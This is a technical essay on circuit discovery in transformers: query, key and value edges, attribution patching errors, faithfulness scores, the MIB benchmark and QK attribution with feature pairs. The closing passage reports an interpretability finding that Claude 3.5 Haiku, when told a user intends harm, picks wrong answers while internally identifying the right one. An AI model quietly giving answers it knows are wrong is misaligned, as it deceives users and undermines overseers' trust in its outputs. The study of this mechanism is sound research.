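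Attention patterns alone would not explain how the S-inhibition heads can write out the position of the first "John" while attending mainly to the second. As the middle row shows, earlier heads have already copied that position information to the second "John".

### Three input nodes in automated searches

ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, can use either kind of graph. In the finer one, each head has separate query, key and value nodes, and every earlier component has an edge to each. The algorithm tests these edges one by one, so it can keep a component's edge to the key while deleting its edges to the query and value. Conmy and colleagues used the coarser graph for their quick IOI search, but their published software now always separates the three inputs.

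In GPT-2 small, a head in layer l, counting from zero, can read from the embedding, 12l earlier heads and l earlier MLPs, which makes 1 + 13l sources. Counting one head per layer, these add up to 870 over the 12 layers, so with 12 heads in each layer there are 10,440 edges into heads. An MLP can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer, which gives 1,014 edges into MLPs. The output can read from all 157 sources.

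| Edges into | One input per head | Three inputs per head |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a total of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923, which is 432 more. The model has exactly 432 query, key and value inputs, so the larger graph presumably has an extra edge from each input to its head.

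Patching every edge takes one run of the model per edge, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, so separate inputs nearly triple the work. Edge attribution patching avoids this. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, using

score = (e′ − e) · ∂F/∂u.

Here e is the earlier component's output on the original prompt, e′ is its output on the altered prompt, F is the measure of success, and u is the input where the edge ends. Each input is the sum of everything that flows into it, so all edges ending at the same input share one gradient. The three edges from one head to another share the same e′ − e and differ only in their gradients.

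When a graph gives each attention head a single input, the gradient for that input is the sum of the query, key and value gradients, so the score of an edge into the head is the sum of the three separate scores. If an earlier head scores 3 through the query, −3 through the value and 0 through the key, the merged edge scores zero, and a search that drops edges with scores near zero will delete it. With separate inputs, the same search would keep the query and value edges.

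Attribution patching scores are only approximate. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of real patching on a Python documentation completion task and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The scores tended to be about twice as large as the real effects, and some of the worst errors involved edges from the embedding. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone, so the method seems most useful as a first filter.

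### When the query and key both change

Real patching has a problem of its own, because an attention score is a product. In a head with one-number queries and keys, let the query be 2 and the key 3 on the original prompt, and let both be 1 on the altered prompt. The score falls from 6 to 1, a drop of 5. The separate patches give the following:

- With only the query patched, the score is 1 × 3 = 3, a drop of 3.
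- With only the key patched, the score is 2 × 1 = 2, a drop of 4.

The two drops add up to 7, which is 2 too many. Writing Δq and Δk for the changes in query and key shows where the difference comes from:

Δ(qk) = k Δq + q Δk + Δq Δk = −3 − 4 + 2 = −5.

The last term appears only when both the query and the key change, so it belongs to neither edge alone. Dividing it evenly would attribute a drop of 2 to the query and a drop of 3 to the key, but this division is only a convention, and we would learn nothing more about the model from it.

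The separate effects also depend on the direction of the experiment. The altered prompt has a score of 1. Restoring only the original query adds 1 and restoring only the original key adds 2, but restoring both adds 5. The separate effects therefore add up to less than the total when a researcher restores information, although they add up to more than the total when a researcher removes it.

When a search deletes edges as it goes, the order in which it tests them can change the circuit it finds. Suppose ACDC deleted any edge whose removal lowered this score by less than 3.5. If it tested the query edge first, it would delete that edge, because the score would drop by only 3. Removing the key edge would then lower the score by only 2 more, so ACDC would delete that edge too. If it tested the key edge first, it would keep that edge, because the score would drop by 4, and delete only the query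 edge. ACDC actually measures changes in the model's predictions, but the order can still matter, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it affected their results.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) addresses the general version of this problem. It improves gradient estimates by adding a second-order term for each component, which captures how the gradient changes as that component changes. Patching several components together also introduces a cross term for every pair. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because the number of steps needed to compute them all grows with the square of the number of components. They point out that the cross terms don't affect the ranking of individual components.

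That is reasonable if the aim is a ranking. But in the example above, the second-order terms for the query alone and the key alone are both zero, because the score is linear in each, so the cross term contains the entire gap. Testing all pairs by brute force is also unattractive, because GPT-2 small has about 1.05 million ways to choose one query edge and one key edge that end at the same head. The induction circuit depends on this kind of match between a query and a key. For such cases, Kamath and colleagues use pairs of query and key features as the unit.

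### Competition between positions

The softmax adds a second interaction, between source positions. Suppose a name mover's scores for "Mary" and "John" are both 2, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. If an earlier head changes the query so that the score for "John" falls to 0, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.88, even though nothing about "Mary" has changed, including its score. The S-inhibition heads appear to work in roughly this way, making the name movers attend less to "John" and therefore more to "Mary".

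An edge can also change the scores a lot without changing the attention pattern, as when it adds 5 to every score. To tell whether an edge matters, one has to know how it affects the scores of the competing positions.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) introduced a version of edge attribution patching whose graph has separate nodes for each token position. Three edges link a head at one position to each position it can attend to, one each for the query, key and value. To score a key edge, the method replaces that one key, then recalculates the attention weights for every position and the head's output. It uses a gradient only to estimate how the new output affects the rest of the model.

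Competition between positions also makes ordinary gradients misleading when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. Elhage and colleagues had warned of this for induction heads. Once the softmax is nearly saturated, small changes to the key have almost no effect, so the gradient attributes little to the key even though the head needs it to find the right position. Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.99995. If patching the key lowers the first score to 0, the weight drops to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.0005, about a thousandth of the true figure. Edge attribution patching relies on this gradient, so it would miss the edge into the key, which induction depends on.

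Hanna and colleagues address such flat gradients by averaging the gradient over several blends of the original and altered prompts. They found that five blends were enough in practice. If the score in this example rose evenly from 0 to 10 across the five blends, the estimated drop would be 0.25, which is only half the true value but large enough for a search to keep the edge. On several of their six tasks, circuits found this way were more faithful than those from plain edge attribution patching, although circuits based on real patching sometimes did better than both.

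### What one head cannot keep apart

Separate inputs show what feeds each part of a head, but they can't separate behaviours that share the same weights. The head that boosts both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" is an example. Elhage and colleagues call such patterns skip-trigrams, since they consist of an earlier token, the current token and the next one, with a gap after the first. For tokens a, b and c, the head's effect has the form

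f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c).

The first factor is how much b attends to a, and the second is how much attending to a raises the logit of c. If "in" and "at" each attend to "keep" with weight 0.5, and attending fully to "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", then the head adds 2 in all four cases:

| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2 | 2 |
| "at" | 2 | 2 |

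To boost only the two real phrases, the table would need zeros in the top right and bottom left. No single head can produce this for a fixed earlier token, because every row of its table is a multiple of the same list of logit effects. Two heads could produce it if one attended from "in" and raised the logit for "mind", and the other attended from "at" and raised the logit for "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in one-layer models and expected other parts of larger models to mask them at least partly.

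A graph with query, key and value edges would describe this head correctly without revealing the bug. Replacing "in" with "at" in the query changes nothing, so the query edge scores zero. Replacing "in" with a word that doesn't attend to "keep" removes the head's whole contribution, so the same edge looks essential. Neither experiment shows that the boost to "bay" is wrong after "in", because the query edge affects only the attention weight, which scales the head's effects on "mind" and "bay" equally.

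### Shared keys and values

Three inputs per head are a natural choice for GPT-2, where every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In models with grouped-query attention, each head has its own query matrix but shares its key and value matrices with the other heads in its group. If four heads share keys and values, anything an earlier component writes into a key can change the attention patterns of all four, and anything it writes into a value can change what all four copy. A key or value edge therefore belongs to the whole group of heads.

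If each group of four query heads shared one key head and one value head, a model the size of GPT-2 small would have 12 query inputs, 3 key inputs and 3 value inputs per layer. This would reduce the number of attention inputs per layer from 36 to 18 and the total number of edges from 32,491 to 16,831.

The heads in a group can still behave differently. Each has its own W_Q, so they can respond to the same key in different ways, and its own W_O, so they can write the same value in different directions. Each head therefore has its own W_QK and W_OV, though these share a factor with those of the other heads in the group. Researchers who want an edge into one head's key can overwrite the key for that head alone while the model is running. But no earlier component could change only that head's key, because whatever it writes into the shared key reaches the other three heads too.

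## How the chosen unit changes a circuit's score

The choice of unit also affects how good a circuit appears to be. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as heads joined by specific connections, but the test that gave it a score of 87% kept whole heads, along with every connection between them. When Miller and colleagues varied the test, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

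### Six choices in an ablation test

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation makes six choices, which Miller and colleagues set out as follows:

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, subspaces or learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | Average |
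| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones | Specific |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it to a run on an altered prompt | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The unit depends partly on token position, because a head at one position is a smaller unit than the same head at all positions. The direction of the test can also change what counts as part of the circuit. If a researcher runs the model on an altered prompt and restores the original outputs of the circuit's heads, the restored information can also reach later components through edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

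For the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and ignoring token positions consistently lowered it. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. By contrast, the circuit for completing Python documentation scored low when restricted to its stated positions, which suggests that important computation happens elsewhere in the prompt.

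### How a circuit can score above 100%

The IOI score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so it can exceed 100%. Suppose some heads add 6 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, giving the full model a difference of 4. A circuit that leaves out the second group scores 6/4, or 150%.

An edge-level circuit can score above 100% even if it includes the heads that subtract. Suppose a signal from an earlier head determines which name one of them suppresses. If the circuit contains both heads but omits the edge between them, the suppression disappears and the score is again 150%. A node-level test would keep that edge automatically and give 100%.

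The score also depends on how researchers average over prompts. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. The IOI circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wang and colleagues scored it with the first method. Miller and colleagues used the second and got much higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent.

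### Keeping a node's other edges

A test that keeps whole nodes can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The task was to copy a word. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training text. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search described earlier, three times per condition with fresh words each time. Five models, five conditions and three runs gave 75 circuits.

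Some edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. Makou and colleagues call these the universal core. They tested it at the edge level, keeping only the edges in the core, and at the source level, keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the core. They say most circuit studies use something close to the source-level test.

In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The largest model's complete circuits averaged 88% in the edge-level test, so the core scored higher in the looser source-level test than the complete circuits did in the stricter one. A first-layer head in that model has 392 outgoing edges, and when a circuit selects one of them, the source-level test also includes the other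 391.

### Different circuits for the same computation

At first, the 75 circuits seemed to show that the models process rare and common words differently. Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words.

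Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by adding the edges found for only one band to the universal core. If those edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. They call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialised, but the extra edges help with every band.

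They also defined a looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this looser core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core had lost relative to the full circuit. The universal core was therefore missing edges that most of the conditions shared.

Repeating the search within a single band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet circuits from one run worked about equally well on the data from another. The likely reason is redundancy. If two routes can carry the same information, ACDC can remove either one but then has to keep the other, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

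A method that never detected specialisation would have produced the same results, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, knocking out attention heads in the last three layers damaged only the copying, and knocking out the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers. ACDC's circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

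The control shows that the method can detect a large difference between two mechanisms, but it is less informative about small ones. In the copying task, the extra edges helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, a statistically significant difference in every model. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the way they replaced activations, because the advantage vanished when they set the activations to zero instead. But setting them to zero left the larger models near chance, where an advantage would be hard to see. When they used average activations, the largest model gained 14 points on the original band and 9 on the others, although that difference was not significant. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

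A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results. The circuits again differed in structure, and the gain on other bands was at least 94% of the gain on the original band. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

The study did not test whether bands use different features inside the same component. Two bands could use the same edge to carry different features, and swapping their circuits would not reveal this. This is realistic, since researchers using the ACC++ tracing method found that one IOI head can carry different signals for different prompt templates. The search also did not distinguish between token positions. The number of edges, 80,581 in the largest model, matches a graph with one input per head rather than separate query, key and value inputs. Two bands could therefore appear to share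 an edge even if one used it through the query and the other through the value.

### Why several circuits can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the criteria for validity.

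One of their networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers with three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible subgraph as a network of its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

In one experiment, researchers tried to interpret 85 circuits by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. More than one assignment can fit the same circuit. For example, a circuit can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second is. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, or some 45,500 across all the circuits.

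They also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

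These networks have no attention, and XOR has only four inputs apart from the added noise, so the test is easy to pass. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out more candidates. But Makou and colleagues' results suggest that many can remain, at least when the candidates are sets of edges between whole heads and MLPs.

Passing a faithfulness test is not enough to support a claim that the model uses one algorithm and not another, because a circuit with a different algorithm might pass too. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model's behaviour.

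### Grading a method by the heads it recovers

Another way to evaluate a search method is to check whether it finds a known circuit, usually Wang and colleagues' 26 IOI heads. *Beyond Patching* recently evaluated a spectral method this way. The method ranks heads using gradients from several paraphrases of each prompt and, unlike patching, needs no altered prompts to find them. Its unit is a head's value and output matrices, without the query and key matrices.

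The spectral method's top ten heads for IOI were all on the list of 26. Its full ranking had an average precision of 0.69, where 1 would mean that all 26 heads came first and a random order would score about 0.18. Variants of edge attribution patching scored between 0.86 and 0.89, mainly because they also found the induction and duplicate token heads. In a separate comparison across twelve tasks, the spectral method labelled seven heads as specific to IOI, and six of them were on the list. The paper calls this "the strongest external validation available" for unsupervised methods of its type.

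The match with the list is evidence that the method finds important heads. But the list came from path patching on whole heads, which is also a search method. Edge attribution patching approximates patching and uses the same kind of altered prompts, so its higher score may partly reflect its similarity to path patching.

The list's boundary is also somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest backup name movers, so a method that found a ninth would lose points. The seventh head that the spectral method labelled as specific to IOI, 8.3, is not on the list. The method may have mislabelled it, or the list may have omitted it, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A smaller circuit also matched the full model more closely than all 26 heads did, so a method that recovers the whole list has not necessarily found the most faithful circuit.

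Miller and colleagues found a reference circuit that clearly didn't match the methods it was used to grade. They used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting that edge to zero breaks the computation, but replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing.

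Conmy and colleagues included the edge in the correct circuit, as the zero test requires. They then graded three search methods that replace values with ones from another prompt, or approximate doing so, and none recovered the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, then regraded all three against the edges that matter under that kind of replacement. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

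Known heads are therefore most useful as a first check. The spectral method also has evidence that doesn't depend on the list of known heads. When the researchers patched the heads it ranked highest in GPT-2 small, the method's rankings did about as well as edge attribution patching on nine of twelve tasks and somewhat worse on the other three.

### Units in the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares search methods on the same tasks and models. One of its tests does not rely on the published list of heads, because it uses a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. It scores a method by the chance that the method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every edge individually scored only 0.28, worse than a random ranking, although the researchers used fewer examples for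 it because it is so slow. A second track tests how well methods locate particular concepts, and its IOI baselines still start from the published heads, which Wang and colleagues identified.

MIB's nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs. To compare circuits made of different units, MIB measures their size in edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one of the 768 coordinates of a node's output in GPT-2 small counts as 1/768 of that number.

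This rule has a large effect on node-level circuits. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 145 of the graph's 11,611 edges as outgoing edges if each head has one input, or 409 of 32,491 if each has three. Both are about 1.25% of the edges. MIB's four smallest circuit sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, so a node-level circuit of any of those sizes can't include even one first-layer head.

Source-level evaluation doesn't count the extra edges that come with keeping a whole head, while MIB counts them toward the circuit's size. Counting them seems fair, since the circuit does keep all of the head's connections. But someone who wants a short list of heads to inspect may not care how many edges those heads have.

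MIB scores a circuit C of the full model N by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. It then combines the results over many circuit sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|, and lower is better. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, while CMD rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

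Whether nodes or edges do better depends on the score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best node-level method had a CMD of 0.27, while the corresponding edge-level method had 0.03 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues think the likely reason is how much each node adds to the measured size of the circuit. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CPR scores, where higher is better, that are sometimes higher for nodes. On simple multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the same node-level method scored 1.87 and the edge-level one 1.05.

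A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperformed the full model on average. The highest CPR in Arad and colleagues' results was 3.20, for an edge-level method on IOI in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The same method had a CMD of 0.04 on that task, which puts the average of f between 0.96 and 1.04, so the two scores must come from different circuits. The circuits used for CPR leave out much of what suppresses the correct answer, while those used for CMD perform much like the full model.

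*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. If those components rank highly, they are included in the smaller circuits and lower f, even though they are important to the model. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to rank components by importance. But the penalty makes sense if the goal is a small circuit that behaves like the model, because a circuit with the suppressing heads but not the heads they counteract doesn't behave like the model.

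## Pairs of features that decide where a head attends

Unlike MIB's circuits, attribution graphs have learned features as nodes, and attention appears only in the edges between them. As a result, the graphs leave out the most important step on some prompts.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

The edges of an attribution graph are linear, so if a feature's output doubled, its direct effect on a later feature would double too. Real attention isn't linear, because a feature can also change the attention pattern. Researchers therefore run the model once, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and treat them as constants when they calculate the edges. This is still common practice, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, does it for Gemma 3 4B, which takes images and text.

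Kamath and colleagues point out that the resulting graphs don't show why a head attended where it did. They also note that the graphs don't show which heads carried the information, because each edge sums the contributions of every head, and every chain of heads, that connects the two features.

Rhyming couplets illustrate the first gap. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features for being near the end of a line make the model attend to the end of the previous line, where it picks up the sound it needs to rhyme with. The transcoder graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* give exact effects, but only for the attention patterns that occurred, so showing that these features direct the attention required separate interventions.

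A graph with frozen attention patterns follows only the value path. In the IOI circuit, it would lead from the name movers back to "Mary" and miss the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which act through the queries. The information flow routes method, which uses less compute and needs no trained features, has the same restriction, as Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) note in *Every Component is a Lookup*.

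Their own method can also trace queries and keys. The residual stream at a source position is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so for a fixed query, the attention score splits into one part per component. With a single run of GPT-2 small per sentence, the method recovered three known links in the IOI circuit and identified whether each ran through a query, key or value. But the versions that follow all three paths give each a third of the credit by convention, rather than measuring its share. Because each part comes from a whole head or MLP, the trace can show that a previous token head affected a key, but not which information in the head's output mattered.

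### Writing an attention score as a sum of pairs

Kamath and colleagues' solution, QK attribution, splits the score into features. It uses SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. With an SAE, one can write the stream at the receiving position i and the source position j as

x_i = Σ_a z_a v_a + b + ε_i and x_j = Σ_c z_c v_c + b + ε_j.

Here a runs over the features active at position i, and c over those active at position j. Each feature contributes its activation z times its direction v. The vector b is the SAE's constant bias, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Putting both sums into s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and multiplying out gives

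s_ij = Σ_a Σ_c z_a z_c (v_aᵀ W_QK v_c) + Σ_a z_a (v_aᵀ W_QK b) + Σ_c z_c (bᵀ W_QK v_c) + bᵀ W_QK b + error terms.

The error terms are all the products that contain ε_i or ε_j. With them included, the sum equals the attention score. If the model normalises the stream before the head reads it, the feature directions need the same rescaling first.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a version of this formula without the error terms and separates the contribution of the weights from that of the prompt. The factor v_aᵀ W_QK v_c depends only on the weights, so researchers can list the pairs of features that a head can match without having to run the model on any text. The activations determine how much each pair contributes on a given prompt.

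To see what the terms mean, take a made-up head that is choosing among the options of a multiple-choice question. At the receiving position, an "about to answer" feature has an activation of 2. At one of the options, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3. The score might break down like this:

| Query side | Key side | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "About to answer" | "Correct answer" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
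| Bias | "Correct answer" | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| "About to answer" | Bias | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Bias | Bias | 0.1 |
| Error terms | Error terms | −0.3 |
| Total | | 4.5 |

The largest contribution, 3 points, disappears if either feature is removed, so it makes sense to treat the pair as the unit. The 1.2 from the query bias makes the head favour correct answers even when the model isn't about to give one. The two contributions from the key bias, 0.5 and 0.1, don't affect where the head attends because, normalisation aside, they are the same for every source position.

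Real breakdowns are much longer. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size and read the top ones. An earlier post, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trains a mask that removes most of the pairs. The reasoning is that most pairs only add noise to the scores and barely affect the attention pattern.

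### Which heads carried an edge

A model has many heads, and a researcher needs to know which of them to examine for a given edge. Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for this. Let the source feature have activation a_s and direction v_s, and let the target feature in the next layer have activation a_t and direction v_t. The loading of head h is

L_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OVʰ v_s) A_h,

where A_h is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Adding up the loadings of all heads in the layer gives the attention part of the edge. The rest comes from the MLP and from information that stays in the stream.

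Suppose a_s is 2 and a_t is 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a middle factor of 0.5 has a loading of 0.9. Another head has a middle factor of 2, so its weights would pass the feature on much more strongly, but its loading is only 0.2 because its attention weight on the source is 0.05.

This calculation works because the two features are only one layer apart, but features in a transcoder graph can be many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five attention layers can go through any of the 12 heads at each layer or stay in the residual stream, which makes 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. The number is larger if we also count the token positions the information could pass through.

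To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. An edge can still combine the effects of several heads in that layer, but not of a chain of heads across layers. They also tried two alternatives that keep transcoders for the MLPs. One adds SAE features for each attention layer's output, and the other uses multi-token transcoders, which are learned replacements for attention layers. In both, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until they dominated the graph.

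The checkpoints have a drawback, though. A transcoder makes the path through an MLP linear, but without transcoders the researchers have to approximate each MLP by its gradient, and the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt at hand. Others have continued to use replacement layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include trained attention units developed by the OpenMOSS group as nodes beside the transcoder features.

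Even with head loadings, the list of relevant heads can be long. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example where it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution. After further training that made the model's attention sparse, five heads were enough. Across ten graphs, reaching 90% took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions than in the original GPT-2. But these shorter lists describe the retrained model, so they don't explain how the original one worked.

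In practice, an analysis of one edge goes as follows:

1. Choose an edge between features at two different token positions.
2. Rank the heads by their loadings on that edge.
3. For the top heads, list the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score between those positions.
4. Strengthen or weaken one of those features in the heads' queries or keys, and check whether the attention and the model's prediction change.

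### Induction with names and rhymes

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on prompts that earlier attribution graphs had failed to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model repeated the name because it had attended to it.

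One hypothesis, based on the token-level induction circuit, is that the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" because the token before "Sally" was also "Aunt". Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates* restates this circuit in terms of features.

In the new graph, a small set of heads carried the edge to "Sally". Their scores were higher for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, which suggested that the heads were matching something broader than one exact word. To test this, the researchers selected heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

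The researchers think they had to intervene on so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

Kamath and colleagues also looked at how information about "Aunt" reached "Sally". Most of the edges between the two tokens connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones ran through the same few heads. The attention scores of these heads came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", although one would expect them to be previous token heads, which attend by position. Position probably matters too, because in a text with several titles a name should attend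 to the most recent one. They left this for later work.

If the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two kinds of match then contribute to the score:

| Feature in the query | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Large | Small |
| "Name of aunt/uncle" | Small | Large |

This pattern shows that the two matches are independent. If the head compared only one number from the query with one number from the key, every entry in the table of contributions would be a row factor times a column factor. Two large entries on one diagonal would then require at least one large entry on the other. The table therefore has rank at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this two-match account a dramatic oversimplification, since other pairs also contributed. For example, the query bias interacted with general name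 features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

Matches can also involve sounds. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared earlier in the poem. The strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The approximate matching happened entirely in the QK circuit. The OV circuit copied as it does in ordinary induction, turning "the current token is a newline" into "say a newline".

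Other induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. These heads tend to be in the middle layers, while induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens. Researchers usually find induction heads by measuring how much each head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. This method misses these inexact matches because the current token has no earlier occurrence.

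Some heads change the meaning of what they copy. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand", the original graph shows "small" features feeding into "large" features. Researchers had guessed that certain heads reverse the meaning but couldn't confirm it. Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carries these edges. Suppressing "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model much less likely to predict "grand", and it began predicting "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The analysis thus explains where the meaning changes and why these heads are active on this prompt.

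### Choosing an answer

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The original graph for the answer "B" had an edge from features on the letter "B" to the output, but it didn't show how the model picked "B" over "A" or "C".

QK attribution identified the pair of features already described for the answer-selection head. The query bias also interacted with the "correct answer" feature in the key. These heads therefore always tend somewhat to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B, with and without adding them to A or C, and took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation.

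The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a harder test of the same mechanism. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each and added a statement implying that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without these statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they were included, about the same as guessing.

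The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model had usually identified the answer. But the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong option because a second pair of features lowered the attention score. The query contained a feature that is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, and the key contained features for harmful content. Their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs in a typical answer-selection head.

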